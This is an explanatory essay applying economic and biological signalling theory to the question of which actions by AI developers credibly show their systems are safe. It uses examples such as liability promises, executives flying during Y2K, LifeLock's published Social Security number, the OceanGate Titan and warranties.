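# Which actions by AI developers are credible signals that their systems are safe

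## How a costly action can reveal what a developer knows

A credible signal of safety is an action by the developer of an artificial intelligence (AI) system that lets outsiders infer that the system is safe, or that the developer is careful, because a developer without that quality would lose too much by doing the same. The idea comes from signalling theory, which began in economics in the early 1970s with studies of used cars and job applicants. Biologists and scholars of international relations later used it to explain why animals and governments sometimes believe one another. In AI, the candidates include executives' use of their own products, warranties, acceptance of legal liability, rewards for outsiders who find flaws, promises to pause development, actual pauses and outside inspection. A careless developer would lose far more than a careful one by taking some of these actions, but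 both would lose about the same, or almost nothing, by taking others.

Signals matter because an AI developer knows things about its systems that nobody else does. Its staff have run the tests, seen the failures and decided which checks to skip. Customers, regulators and the public see the finished product and the company's account of it. Economists call this kind of private information the sender's "type". Here the sender is the developer, its type is either "safe" or "unsafe", and the problem is to find an action that a safe developer would take and an unsafe one would not.

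### Hidden safety and free claims

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) shows how hidden quality can prevent trade. In its example, the quality of used cars is spread evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at its quality and a buyer values it at one and a half times that, so both could gain from a sale. But buyers cannot tell the cars apart. At a price of 1, only owners whose cars are worth 1 or less to them will sell, so the average quality on offer is 0.5. That average car is worth only 0.75 to a buyer, who will not pay 1 for it. Lowering the price does not help, because the owners of the better remaining cars then withdraw them. At every price, the average car on offer is worth at most three quarters of the price to a buyer, so nobody trades.

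A developer that spends six months on testing faces the same pressure. If customers cannot see the difference, it can charge only what its careless rival charges. As Akerlof points out, the return on good quality goes mostly to the whole group of sellers, because buyers judge by the group's average. Used cars are easier to judge in one respect, since a driver discovers a bad gearbox fairly soon. Customers of an AI system quickly learn how capable it is, but they learn very little about how likely it is to fail badly. Suppose a safe developer has a 1% chance of a serious failure each year and an unsafe one has a 10% chance, and an outsider initially considers the two equally likely. After one year without a failure, the outsider should think there is a 52% chance that the developer is safe. After five such years, the probability is still only 62%.

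Even a statement that is easy to make can be credible when the speaker and listener want the same thing. A passenger reading a map aloud, for example, has no reason to mislead the driver. But developers of safe and unsafe systems both gain from being believed, so both will say that their systems are safe. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, applies this reasoning to the ethics principles that AI companies publish. A declaration of good intent can work as a signal only if the companies that make it reliably behave well. Rosenstock therefore asks how hard a signal is to send without doing what it stands for. Publishing principles on a website is easy for a company that doesn't follow them.

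### Spence's job applicants

In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) asked how an employer could learn about applicants whose ability it cannot observe. His model has two groups of workers, a less productive group worth 1 each to the employer and a more productive group worth 2 each. Anyone can acquire education, which in the model does not increase a worker's output. An amount y of education costs a less productive worker y and a more productive worker only y/2, counting time and effort as well as fees.

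Now suppose the employer believes that anyone with at least a certain amount of education, y\*, is productive, and so pays those applicants 2 and everyone else 1. Each worker will choose either no education or exactly y\*, because any other amount adds cost without adding pay. A less productive worker nets 1 without education and 2 − y\* with it, and so chooses none if y\* is above 1. A more productive worker nets 1 without education and 2 − y\*/2 with it, and so chooses y\* if y\* is below 2. For any threshold between 1 and 2, then, only the more productive workers acquire the education, and the employer's belief is correct. Education is then a separating signal, meaning that only one type chooses to send it and the observer can therefore tell the types apart.

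Education can sort the two groups only if it costs them different amounts. If it cost both the same, it would be worthwhile for both or for neither. But a difference in cost is not enough by itself. In Spence's example, if workers could get only one unit of education or three, one unit would not distinguish the productive workers from the others, and three would cost the productive workers more than they gained.

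Both types may also behave alike, an outcome economists call pooling. In one version, nobody acquires education, because the employer already pays everyone the average wage and the raise to 2 would be less than the cost of the education. In another, everybody acquires a modest amount, because the employer would take a lack of it as proof of low productivity. The employer then cannot use education to tell applicants apart. Spence notes that this can happen even when education costs both groups the same. A published safety policy could easily become uninformative in the same way, because every developer will publish one once customers are alarmed by its absence.

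Spence wrote about senders who are numerous and rarely in the market, and who therefore have no reputation for honesty to protect. The leading AI developers, however, are few and deal with the same customers and regulators year after year. The risk of losing their reputation can help deter them from sending false signals, as the cost of education does in Spence's model, provided that outsiders eventually find out who misled them.

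### A promise to pay for failure

The two developers above have yearly chances of serious failure of 1% and 10%. Suppose being believed safe is worth $50 million a year to either of them, in extra sales or lighter scrutiny. A developer can promise to pay a sum F if its system fails seriously during the year. The promise costs the safe developer 0.01F on average and the unsafe one 0.10F. We assume for now that each developer knows its own chance of failure, decides based on average costs and gains, and can afford to pay F.

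The unsafe developer will not promise if 0.10F is more than $50 million, so F must be above $500 million to deter it. The safe developer will promise if 0.01F is less than $50 million, so F must be below $5 billion. If F is between $500 million and $5 billion, only the safe developer will promise.

| Promised payment F | Average cost to the safe developer | Average cost to the unsafe developer | Who promises |
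|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $1 million | $10 million | Both |
| $1 billion | $10 million | $100 million | Only the safe one |
| $10 billion | $100 million | $1 billion | Neither |

In general, if V is the value of being believed, and p and q are the failure chances of the safe and the unsafe developer, the promise separates the two developers when F lies between V/q and V/p. This range narrows as the two chances get closer. If the unsafe developer's chance were 2% instead of 10%, F would have to lie between $2.5 billion and $5 billion, and if the chances were equal, no sum would work. Lower risks also raise the required sum. If both chances were a hundred times smaller, at 0.01% and 0.1%, the range would be $50 billion to $500 billion, more than most firms could pay.

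Outsiders' beliefs about developers who stay silent also matter, as the employer's beliefs do in Spence's model. Suppose outsiders think that nine in ten developers are safe and give every silent developer $45 million worth of trust. A safe developer would then gain only $5 million by promising $1 billion, and the promise would cost it $10 million on average, so it stays silent. Public trust can therefore remove a safe developer's reason to send an informative signal.

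If the promised payment is just above $500 million, the safe developer gives up about $5 million a year on average to gain $50 million. The unsafe developer would give up slightly more than $50 million, so it never makes the promise, and the signal stays credible without anyone paying that larger cost.

Biologists took a long time to agree on whether a signal must be costly to be honest, and some still argue about it. The handicap principle, which Amotz Zahavi proposed in the 1970s, holds that a signal is honest because it is wasteful. Only a healthy peacock, for example, can sustain such a large tail. Alan Grafen modelled the idea mathematically in 1990 and concluded that a character which signals quality "must be a handicap" (quoted in *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling*). *The Handicap Principle*, a critical review, disputes that reading of the model. Grafen's equations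 give only the marginal cost, meaning the cost of signalling a little more, and don't determine an honest sender's total cost. In *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language*, Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom (2001) constructed versions of two standard models, including Grafen's, in which honest signals cost nothing even though the interests of sender and receiver conflict. They advised researchers to measure what a sender would lose by departing from honest behaviour, since the honest signal itself may cost nothing.

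A developer can promise to pay if its system fails. If a safe developer's chance of failure were zero, this promise would cost it nothing and would still deter an unsafe rival from making the same one. HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *Why are some animal and human signals honest, while others are deceptive?*, a summary of newer work by Szabolcs Számadó, István Zachar and Dustin Penn, focuses on what faking a signal would cost a particular sender, given its alternatives. Under the same theory, animals close to death sometimes exaggerate their displays because they have little future left to protect. A company about to run out of money is in a similar position, so its promises deserve less weight.

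Visible sacrifice is therefore a poor guide to whether a developer's systems are safe. An expensive action may be equally expensive for developers whose systems are unsafe, and a promise that costs almost nothing to make may be very informative. In *The application of animal signaling theory to human phenomena*, Cronk warned anthropologists that some honest signals are not costly and that some of the costs senders bear do nothing to keep them honest.

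### When burning money works

Suppose a developer publicly destroys a sum of money B instead of making a promise, or spends it on something equally useless to it, such as a lavish advertising campaign with no facts in it. Both types pay B. If both gain $50 million from being believed, both will burn any amount below that and neither will burn more, so no value of B tells them apart. This is the case of equal costs in Spence's model, even if the developer calls the expense a demonstration of commitment.

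The result is different if the two types gain different amounts from being believed. Phillip Nelson suggested in the 1970s that advertising could work like this, and Paul Milgrom and John Roberts formalized the argument in 1986. Customers who try a product come back only if it is good. Suppose a safe developer, once believed, keeps its customers and gains $250 million, while an unsafe one is soon found out and gains $50 million. Burning any sum between those amounts now separates them, because only the safe developer would recover the money.

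This argument holds only if faults are "soon found out". That is likely when customers notice them in ordinary use, as with a coding assistant that breaks the programs it edits, but not when failures are rare and serious. Suppose the two developers have the earlier 1% and 10% yearly chances of a serious failure, each earns $50 million a year from being believed, and customers leave after the first such failure. Over five years the safe developer can expect about $245 million and the unsafe one about $205 million. To distinguish them, the expense would have to fall between those two figures, which would use up most of the safe developer's gain. The promise of payment distinguishes them for about a tenth of that gain. A large expense may therefore be some evidence that a product pleases its users, but it is much weaker evidence that the product won't one day cause a disaster.

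### Four kinds of cost

The promise and the bonfire differ in when the developer bears the cost and whether it bears it at all. Fearon (1997) drew this distinction in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* for governments that want other governments to believe them. A leader can sink costs, for instance by mobilising troops, which takes money at once, or tie hands, by making a public commitment that voters will punish the leader for breaking. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and on average they do better by tying their hands, even though this makes war more likely. The sender bears a sunk cost now, whatever happens later, but bears a contingent cost only if it breaks its promise or, in the case of a developer that guarantees its product, if the system fails.

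*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) separates two questions that Fearon's pair combines: whether the sender incurs the cost now or later, and whether the cost depends on what the sender then does. Crossing them gives four kinds of cost, two of them new. Instalment costs fall due in the future whatever the sender does, like the upkeep of a military base abroad. Reducible costs are incurred at once, but the sender can recover them by keeping its word. For example, a government that builds air-raid shelters during a crisis reduces the cost of carrying out a threat of war. Real signals usually mix several kinds of cost, as when a government incurs a sunk cost to build a military base and an instalment cost to run it.

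The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University applied the four kinds to AI in a 2023 brief, which includes a case study of Anthropic's delayed release of its model Claude. The table pairs one of the brief's examples of each kind with the results of four experiments by Quek. In December 2017, Quek asked 1,707 American adults to read about a country that threatens war over territory and to rate, from 0 to 6, how likely it was to carry out the threat. Each person read that the threat's cost was 0, 2 or 10 out of 10.

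| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | AI example | Average rating at a cost of 0, 2 and 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later, only if it breaks its word | A public commitment to test and evaluate models | 4.45, 4.18, 4.91 |
| Sunk | Now, whatever happens | Large investments in testing facilities | 3.42, 2.99, 4.27 |
| Instalment | Later, whatever happens | Continuing verification of AI systems | 4.00, 3.85, 4.35 |
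| Reducible | Now, but it recovers the cost by keeping its word | Investment in models whose workings people can interpret | 3.11, 4.04, 4.95 |

High sunk costs and high tied-hands costs made the threat more believable than a threat that carried no cost, but low ones did not. Even high instalment costs made too small a difference to rule out chance, perhaps because readers discounted future payments. Only reducible costs raised credibility at both the low and high levels. These results come from lay readers judging an imaginary war, and they show what people find convincing, which may not be what separates honest senders from dishonest ones. With every kind of cost, readers on average rated even the threat that carried no cost above the middle of the scale, which is a little worrying because people may also give credence to promises that have no penalty attached.

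The kind of cost a signal carries does not determine whether it distinguishes careful developers from careless ones. Testing facilities, an example from CSET, are a sunk cost that a careless developer with plenty of money could afford as easily as a careful one. A public commitment to test models ties a developer's hands only if somebody would notice missing tests and penalize the developer for them. Investment in interpretable models seems better at distinguishing the two, because a developer that intends to look inside its systems and fix what it finds recovers more of the investment, which leaves a careless developer with a higher net cost.

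Contingent costs also give a developer an added reason to be careful, which lasts after it has sent the signal. A developer that has promised to pay $1 billion if it fails saves an average of $10 million a year for every percentage point by which it lowers its annual chance of failing. Burning $100 million adds no such incentive.

### Five tests for a signal

The examples so far yield five conditions that an action by a developer should meet before outsiders treat it as evidence of safety.

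1. The signal costs an unsafe developer more than a safe one. The promise of payment meets this test, since its average cost rises with the chance of failure. Burned money fails it, and works only in the special case where the safe developer has more to gain.

2. For the unsafe developer, that cost exceeds the reward for being believed. A promise of $100 million costs the unsafe developer ten times as much as the safe one, and the unsafe developer makes it anyway, because $10 million is a good price for $50 million. The reward can also grow. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, a study of how the United States might reassure rival states about its use of powerful AI, describe this as the power shift problem: penalties that look large today may look trivial beside what a country could gain with much stronger AI. A company's version is simple to work out. If being believed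 safe comes to be worth $500 million a year, the promise of $1 billion no longer keeps the unsafe developer away.

3. Outsiders can see the signal, and the sender cannot easily undo it. A guarantee that the developer may withdraw at a week's notice costs either type very little, since an unsafe developer can cancel it at the first sign of trouble. Quek raises the same difficulty about instalment costs. Some are irrevocable, but where the sender can stop paying, it needs some further commitment to make the payments believable.

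4. The sender knows its own risk. An unsafe developer that puts its chance of failure at 1% will reckon the cost of a $1 billion promise at $10 million and will make the promise in good faith.

5. The cost follows the harm in question. Spence remarks that a characteristic can be a signal for some jobs and not for others, because its cost may vary with one ability and not with another. In the same way, a developer that refunds its customers for every hour of lost service has given evidence about the reliability of its servers. Outsiders learn nothing from the refund about whether the system would help somebody make a weapon.

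The models assume that developers know their own risk, but outsiders can infer from a separating signal only how safe a developer believes it is. If three of ten unsafe developers sincerely believed they were safe, they would make the $1 billion promise along with ten safe developers. The average chance of failure among those thirteen would be about 3% a year. That is lower than the 5.5% average among all twenty, so the promise would still be informative, but it is three times the 1% that an outsider would infer from the simple model. If the whole industry underestimated the same danger, every developer would promise, and outsiders would learn nothing from the promises.

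Meeting all five tests does not guarantee honesty. *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs* cautions biologists that a model with an honest outcome may also have outcomes in which some senders deceive, and that senders and receivers may settle on one of those. The same caution applies to signals from AI developers.

### The system and the developer

In the worked example, outsiders wanted to know only one number, the yearly chance of failure. In practice, they want to know both whether a particular system is dangerous and whether its developer is careful, meaning that it looks for problems and would act on what it found. A careful developer can still release a dangerous system if the best available tests miss the danger, while a careless developer's system may be harmless because it is not capable of much.

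In *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, the AI policy researcher Brundage calls a system or an organisation benign if it is not a significant danger to third parties. He wants outsiders to be confident that a developer will not cause a catastrophe by accident, help others to cause one, or let thieves take a model and use it to cause one. He also wants them to be confident that the organisation's statements about risks, safeguards and uses are complete and accurate, that it has no plans to do harm, and that any change in those plans would show early enough for others to respond. He thinks giving outsiders this confidence is worth a great deal of effort, because developers who cannot tell whether their rivals are being careful have a reason to cut corners themselves.

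The same action can be good evidence about whether a system is safe and poor evidence about whether its developer is careful, or the reverse. A promise to pay for failures is evidence about the system, because the developer owes the money however hard it tried to prevent them. Spending on testing is evidence of the developer's care, but much weaker evidence that the tests were good enough. Inspection can provide evidence about either, depending on what the inspectors see. Brundage mentions that a laboratory could deceptively choose which model to show its auditors. A favourable report would then be misleading about the company, even though it was true of the model they examined.

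Findings about a system lose most of their value when the developer replaces it. A reputation for care carries over from one model to the next, which makes it more useful, but it can also go out of date. Patell and Guest point out that the standard models treat a sender's type as fixed, whereas a government's officials and their aims change. They call this the type shift problem. A company has the same problem when it gets a new chief executive, loses its safety staff or comes under pressure from a competitor. A binding contract to pay for failures stays in force through such changes, but an inference about the character of the people who signed it may no longer hold once they leave.

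## Executives and staff using their own product

An executive who rides in her company's driverless car, or lets its software manage her bank account, bears some of the risk she asks customers to accept. She knows more about that risk than they do, so they may learn something from her willingness to bear it. She is harmed only if the product fails, and the average harm is greater for an executive whose product fails more often, so using one's own product passes the first of the five tests. It usually fails the second, because the expected harm is tiny compared with what an executive gains from being believed.

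### The price of an executive's risk

Economists put a price on small risks of death by looking at what people will pay to avoid them. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death. The U.S. Department of Transportation currently publishes that figure as the "value of a statistical life" for analyses with a 2025 base year.

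If an executive uses her company's product 200 times a year and each use has a 1 in a million chance of killing her, her expected cost is 200 × 0.000001 × $14.2 million, or $2,840 a year. The table gives the same calculation for more dangerous products, and the expected deaths among a million customers who use the product as often as she does.

| Chance of death per use | Expected yearly cost to the executive | Her chance of surviving the year | Yearly deaths among a million customers |
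|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $2,840 | 99.98% | About 200 |
| 1 in 100,000 | $28,400 | 99.8% | About 2,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $284,000 | 98% | About 20,000 |

Suppose an executive owns $100 million of her company's shares, which would lose a tenth of their value if customers began to doubt the product. To protect that $10 million, she would accept the personal risk of using the product even if it were unsafe. Executives of safe and unsafe companies would therefore all use their products, and customers could not tell the companies apart this way. Her survival would also be weak evidence of safety, because a product that kills 2,000 customers a year would very probably leave her unharmed.

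The official figure is an average for ordinary people facing small risks. A rich executive might value her own life ten times as highly, but at a risk of 1 in 100,000 per use, the cost of 200 uses a year would still be only $284,000. The figure also understates the cost of large risks, since hardly anyone would accept certain death for $14.2 million. At 1 in 100 per use, a single use costs at least $142,000, and someone who used the product 200 times would have a 13% chance of surviving the year. An executive who knew that would not use the product, whatever her shares were worth. Personal exposure can therefore distinguish safe from unsafe products when the unsafe ones often kill their users, as an experimental aircraft or a deep-sea submersible might. It is almost no use for products that rarely fail for any one user but whose failures are disastrous across millions of users.

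### Executives in the air

In 1999 the Chinese government ordered the heads of the country's airlines to be in the air on 1 January 2000, according to South China Morning Post's *Mainland orders air chiefs aloft in acid test of Y2K readiness*. The Independent's *Inside the World of Travel* described a milder directive that asked executives to "consider" flying. Many older computers stored only the last two digits of the year, and engineers feared that they would malfunction when they read 2000 as 1900, a problem known as Y2K. At Air China, a deputy director and former pilot, Zhang Fugui, was to fly from Shenzhen to Beijing on 31 December and hand the aircraft to his boss, who would fly it back the next day. China Southern's president planned to be on a flight to California, and one of its vice-presidents would pilot a Boeing 757, according to South China Morning Post's *Executive ready to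 pilot airline's Y2K destiny*.

The Irish Times' *China takes on fears of Y2K air risk* reports that the official in charge of China's preparations said airline directors' willingness to fly showed their strong confidence that they had solved the Y2K problem. But their flying is evidence of confidence only if they could have refused. If the government expects every airline chief to fly, the chiefs of unprepared airlines will board too, so passengers can't infer from it that an airline is prepared.

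Ordering airline executives to fly during the Y2K changeover can make flying safer. The Los Angeles Times' *Airlines' Y2K Readiness* observed that such an order gives executives an excellent reason to take their preparations seriously, and they had months to act on it. Qantas instead planned to keep its executives on the ground, where they could respond to problems. A careful airline might easily prefer that, so an executive's absence from the aircraft was not a sign that the airline doubted its preparations.

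Hong Kong International Airport's *Hong Kong airport operates smoothly through millennium rollover* (2000) reports sixteen flights between 10 p.m. and 1.30 a.m. that night, all without incident. Good preparation and an exaggerated danger would both have led to this result, so we can't tell from it whether the executives had known their aircraft were ready.

Jane Garvey, then head of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), also pledged to fly across the country that New Year's Eve, The Independent reported. One of her successors, Steve Dickson, made a similar promise about the Boeing 737 MAX, which regulators had grounded after two crashes killed 346 people. He told the Senate in June 2020 that before the aircraft returned to service, he would fly it himself and would have to be satisfied that he'd put his own family aboard, according to the FAA (2020). He flew it for two hours on 30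 September, after completing the new pilot training and a simulator session, and the agency lifted the grounding in November.

Dickson was the regulator and had no aircraft to sell, which makes his assurance more credible than a manufacturer's, but the flight itself added almost nothing to it. Even if the repaired aircraft had still crashed once in 100,000 flights, his risk on this flight would have been valued at $142 at the official rate. Dickson seems to have understood this, since he said in remarks published by the FAA (2020) that the flight was separate from the certification process and that, as a pilot, he wanted to experience the training and handling for himself. That is a good reason for a decision-maker to try a product. The long technical review, which also involved the Canadian, Brazilian and European authorities, gave passengers better grounds for confidence.

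### LifeLock's published number

Starting in 2006, the American company LifeLock sold protection against identity theft for about $10 a month, and its advertisements displayed the Social Security number of its chief executive, Todd Davis. Criminals can use a person's Social Security number to borrow in that person's name. Davis said publishing his number showed "how confident I am" in the service, according to the Washington State Attorney General's *Company agrees to pay $11 million for consumers*.

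In some ways, Davis publishing his number was a better signal than an executive's flight. He chose to send the signal, everybody could see it, and he could not take the number back once it had appeared on the side of a truck. It also invited attack, so he was much more exposed than an ordinary customer.

In 2007 a man in Texas took out a $500 loan in Davis's name, and Davis learned of it only when the unpaid debt reached a collection agency. *Cracking LifeLock*, a 2010 Phoenix New Times article, counted at least 13 thefts of his identity since 2007 in police records. Someone in Georgia had run up an AT&T phone bill, for which a collection agency was seeking $2,390, and others had opened accounts with a bank, an electricity company and a gift basket seller. According to IAPP (2010), an association of privacy professionals, Davis replied that not all of these were "true identity thefts" and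 that the service had blocked hundreds of other attempts. If he was right, the service may have worked fairly well for a man who had advertised his number, but LifeLock had been guaranteeing its customers that identity theft would never happen to them.

Davis bore very little of the cost. The firms that had given credit to the impostors were left with the unpaid bills, and LifeLock employees reported the crimes to the police for him. The company said in May 2008 that it had signed up its millionth customer, and a million customers at $10 a month pay $120 million a year. An executive with no faith in the product could still have thought the risk worth taking.

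Davis's exposure also failed the fifth test, because it didn't match the harm that worried customers. LifeLock mainly placed fraud alerts on credit files, which warn lenders to check who is applying for a new account. In 2010 the Federal Trade Commission charged that these alerts did nothing against the misuse of existing accounts, the most common form of identity theft. The alerts worked best against the opening of new accounts, which made up only 17% of cases in a survey the agency released in 2007. Thieves who used Davis's published number were mostly opening new accounts, so even if they had all failed, customers would have learned little about how well LifeLock protected against other identity theft.

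LifeLock paid $12 million to settle charges by the agency and 35 states, and Davis personally paid $10,000. In 2015 the company paid another $100 million to settle charges that it had violated the 2010 order by failing to secure customers' data and by advertising falsely, according to the FTC (2015). Two of Davis's colleagues, a co-founder and the company's spokesman, had also given out their own numbers at the start but soon stopped. In hindsight, their decision to stop was more informative than their initial willingness to share the numbers.

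### The Titan

Stockton Rush, the chief executive of OceanGate, accepted a much larger risk. His company built a submersible, the Titan, to take paying passengers to the wreck of the Titanic, about 3,800 metres down. Builders of deep-diving submersibles normally use steel or titanium for the hull, but the Titan's was largely carbon fibre. Rush was piloting the Titan on 18 June 2023 when it imploded, killing him and the four others on board.

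Rush had been warned repeatedly. In January 2018 David Lochridge, OceanGate's director of marine operations, submitted a report listing 26 components that needed correction or further attention. At a meeting the next day, Rush told him that he had "no desire to die" and thought this was "one of the safest things I will ever do", according to the transcript in BBC News' *Boss of Titan sub firm said*. OceanGate fired Lochridge four days later. That spring more than 20 submersible specialists signed a letter urging Rush to follow established industry practice.

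In December 2018 OceanGate's chief executive, Stockton Rush, took the Titan submersible down alone to 3,939 metres. OceanGate announced that the dive had completely validated its engineering, although the hull's monitoring system had logged 153 acoustic incidents per sensor during it. The following May a pilot found a crack in the hull about four feet long, running a third of the way around. The company then told waiting customers that it had lost its support ship, but did not mention the crack. This account comes from the U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025).

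The hull that imploded was the second one OceanGate built. According to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Marine transportation safety investigation report M23A0169*, the company had tested it four times at pressures equal to or greater than those at the Titanic, whereas normal engineering practice is to put full-scale models through hundreds or even thousands of cycles. As a result, OceanGate did not know how many dives the hull would survive. In July 2022, people on board heard a loud bang as the Titan surfaced, and the company did not inspect the hull thoroughly afterwards.

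Rush misled customers about delays and damage, but he probably wasn't bluffing about the hull. If he had privately put the chance of an implosion at 1 in 100, he would have had good reason to let somebody else pilot the dives. His presence was strong evidence that he thought the hull would hold. But his opinion told outsiders very little about whether it would hold, which is what they needed to know. The signal failed the fourth test, which requires the sender to know the risk.

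OceanGate's resistance to criticism partly explains both why its chief executive, Rush, sincerely trusted the Titan and why the submersible was dangerous. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada found that the company tended to marginalise its own experts and reject outside ones, that confirmation bias and groupthink probably shaped its decisions, and that its view of the risk largely reflected Rush's worldview. The people most likely to correct him left or lost their jobs. The U.S. Coast Guard found that his confidence influenced employees, contractors and paying passengers.

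There is also a selection effect. Suppose ten executives owned identical submersibles and each made an honest but imperfect estimate of the danger. Those who climbed in would be the ones with the lowest estimates, who on average would have underestimated the danger most. An executive's willingness to go first with an untested technology may therefore be better evidence of her optimism than of the technology's safety.

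### Cars, agents and chatbots

AI executives and staff use their own products in several ways, which differ considerably in who gets hurt when something goes wrong. In the table, an "agent" is an AI system that carries out tasks on a computer by itself, such as answering email or editing files.

| Use | Who suffers from a serious failure | Is the executive or employee among them? | How their position differs from a customer's |
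|---|---|---|---|
| An executive rides in the company's driverless car | Passengers, pedestrians, cyclists and people in other cars | Yes, as a passenger | They may choose the route, the hour and the weather |
| An executive gives an agent access to her own computer and accounts | The executive, and everyone whose messages or details she holds | Yes | She has backups, a security team and money to absorb a loss |
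| Staff use a new chatbot before its release | Children, people in distress, and victims of crimes that it helps somebody commit | Rarely | They know its faults, and their version may have different safeguards |

Of these, the car puts an executive closest to the customer's position, since a crash that would kill a customer would kill her too. But riding in it doesn't expose her to the risks it poses to people outside. In November 2021, Kyle Vogt, a founder of General Motors' driverless-car company Cruise, rode through San Francisco in one of its cars with nobody at the wheel. In October 2023, another Cruise car struck a pedestrian whom a human driver had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over, a danger Vogt could not have faced as a passenger.

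An executive who gives an agent access to her own mail and files risks a loss, and announcing it also attracts attackers, as it did for Davis. But suppose the worst likely outcome would cost her $1 million, and has a 0.1% chance of happening each year with a safe agent and a 1% chance with an unsafe one. Her expected annual cost is then $1,000 with the safe agent and $10,000 with the unsafe one, and neither would deter someone with millions in shares. Her experience would be more useful to customers if she used an ordinary account with the default settings and no one from the company on hand to repair the damage. Even then, it would be evidence only about harms such as lost files and leaked messages, not about whether the same agent helps a stranger break into a hospital's network.

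Staff use differs from executive use in scale. If 5,000 employees each make 50 requests a day, they make 5 million in 20 working days, and a fault that appears once in a million ordinary requests would turn up about five times. This is a serious test, and a company that acts on what it finds will have a safer product. But outsiders benefit from the evidence only if the company publishes it. The employees are also adults who mostly want help with their work, so almost none of those 5 million requests would come from a lonely 13-year-old who talks to the chatbot every night, or from somebody trying to make a weapon.

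Staff use is an even weaker signal. Employees use new models because the models make them faster, so a careless developer will give staff access as readily as a careful one, and perhaps sooner. A model used inside the company may also have access to the company's code and security systems before any outsider has examined the model. A developer that limits its staff's use of a new model, as Anthropic has done, gives up some of that speed, which may be better evidence of care than boasting that the whole company relies on the model.

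### Sharing the risk of catastrophe

Some defenders of AI companies argue that if advanced AI caused a global catastrophe, its developers and their children would die along with everyone else. They conclude that developers would be unlikely to keep building it unless they thought the danger was very small.

AI company leaders' public statements don't fit well with the idea that executives' use of their own products shows they think those products are safe. In May 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. All three companies kept building more powerful systems.

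Continuing to build AI that might cause a catastrophe can be rational for a company's leader if she considers only her own interests. She faces that risk whether or not she uses her own product, and if rivals would carry on without her, she faces most of it even if her company stops. Her choice therefore depends on how much risk her company adds. Suppose she thinks the chance of a catastrophe is 10% if her company stops and 10.1% if it continues. Continuing adds a tenth of a percentage point to her own risk of death, which costs her $14,200 at the official rate of $14.2 million per life, or $142,000 if she values her life ten times as highly. A founder's shares may be worth thousands of times more. Across the world's population of about 8 billion, the same increase in risk amounts to 8 million expected deaths.

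She may also believe that her company is more careful than its rivals and that its presence lowers the chance from 10% to 9.9%. Her belief that the danger is large then gives her a personal reason to continue. Outsiders who see a company continue therefore can't tell whether its leaders put the risk at one in a million or one in ten.

The argument is stronger for a developer with no close rivals, because its decision to stop would remove the danger. Even then, a decision to continue would show only what its leaders believe, and they could be as wrong as Rush was. They may also be more willing to gamble than other people, since they stand to gain unusual wealth and fame if the project succeeds.

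### Refusing to use the product

Outsiders can learn much more from somebody's refusal to use their company's product than from their use of it. Suppose an outsider thinks a developer is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and that 1% of executives at safe developers would refuse to use their own product, compared with 10% at unsafe ones. Seeing an executive use the product raises the probability that the developer is safe from 50% to only 52%. Seeing one refuse lowers it to 9%. Nearly everybody uses their company's product, whereas a refusal is rare and goes against the person's own interest.

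OceanGate's engineering director, Tony Nissen, testified in 2024 that Rush had wanted him to pilot the Titan and that he had answered "I'm not getting in it", as reported in PBS's *Doomed Titan submersible sent 'all good here' among final texts, hearing reveals* (2024). A passenger who had heard this before paying would have learned more from it than from all of Rush's dives. But the reason for a refusal matters, and Nissen said he did not trust the crew who operated the vessel, according to Quartz, which is a different complaint from a weak hull. His separate objection to the hull would have been more useful to a buyer. In spring 2019 he refused to approve the planned Titanic expedition because the hull was flexing too much, and OceanGate fired him that July.

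The products that executives let their children use may be informative in the same way. Chatbots are especially likely to harm children, and a parent who has read the company's test results knows more about that risk than other parents do. But some parents restrict all screens, which is little evidence about any one product. It would be stronger evidence if an executive let her daughter use a competitor's chatbot but not her own company's, or allowed help with homework but banned the artificial companions that her company sells. Permission is weaker evidence than a ban, because she knows her child well and can sit beside her while she uses the product.

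Outsiders rarely hear about employees who refuse to use their company's product. A company will publicise an executive who uses it but not an engineer who won't, and the engineer could risk their job by speaking out. An outside body could get around this by surveying staff anonymously and publishing the results whatever they are. The survey might ask employees whether they would let a 13-year-old of their own use the product alone.

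## Warranties and payment guarantees

A company that guarantees its product bears the risk for all its customers, not just the one customer's share that an executive bears by using it. In the earlier example of a product that kills its user once in 100,000 uses, the executive's own risk was worth $28,400 a year. If her company had a million customers and promised $14.2 million for each death, it could expect 2,000 deaths and $28.4 billion in payments a year, so nobody who knew the risk would make that promise.

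A warranty, the seller's contractual promise to pay or repair if the product fails, is the standard example of a contingent cost. In *Warranties*, a survey of the economics, Wehrt (1998) points out that courts will enforce a warranty as long as the seller still exists.

### What buyers can infer from a warranty

In 1977 Michael Spence extended his reasoning about job applicants to warranties. In his model many sellers compete, and those with better products offer larger warranties because they expect fewer claims. Buyers who know this pattern can judge quality from the size of the warranty.

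*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) studies a single seller whose buyers have no experience of its product. Suppose a buyer values a working machine at $1,000 and a broken one at nothing, and the seller knows whether its machines fail 1% or 10% of the time. With a full warranty, the seller can charge $1,000 and refund it all if the machine breaks. It then keeps $990 on average if its machines are reliable and $900 if they are not. Suppose the seller instead asks $950 and offers no warranty. A reliable seller would make $40 less this way than with the warranty, so the offer must come from an unreliable one. Its machine is worth at most $900 to the buyer, who should refuse.

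In Grossman's model, both kinds of seller therefore offer the full warranty, and buyers learn something about the seller only when a warranty is missing. A buyer with a full warranty doesn't need to know which kind of seller they have, since the refund makes up for any failure. But people who never bought the machine get no refund, and if it can injure them, they still want to know how often it fails.

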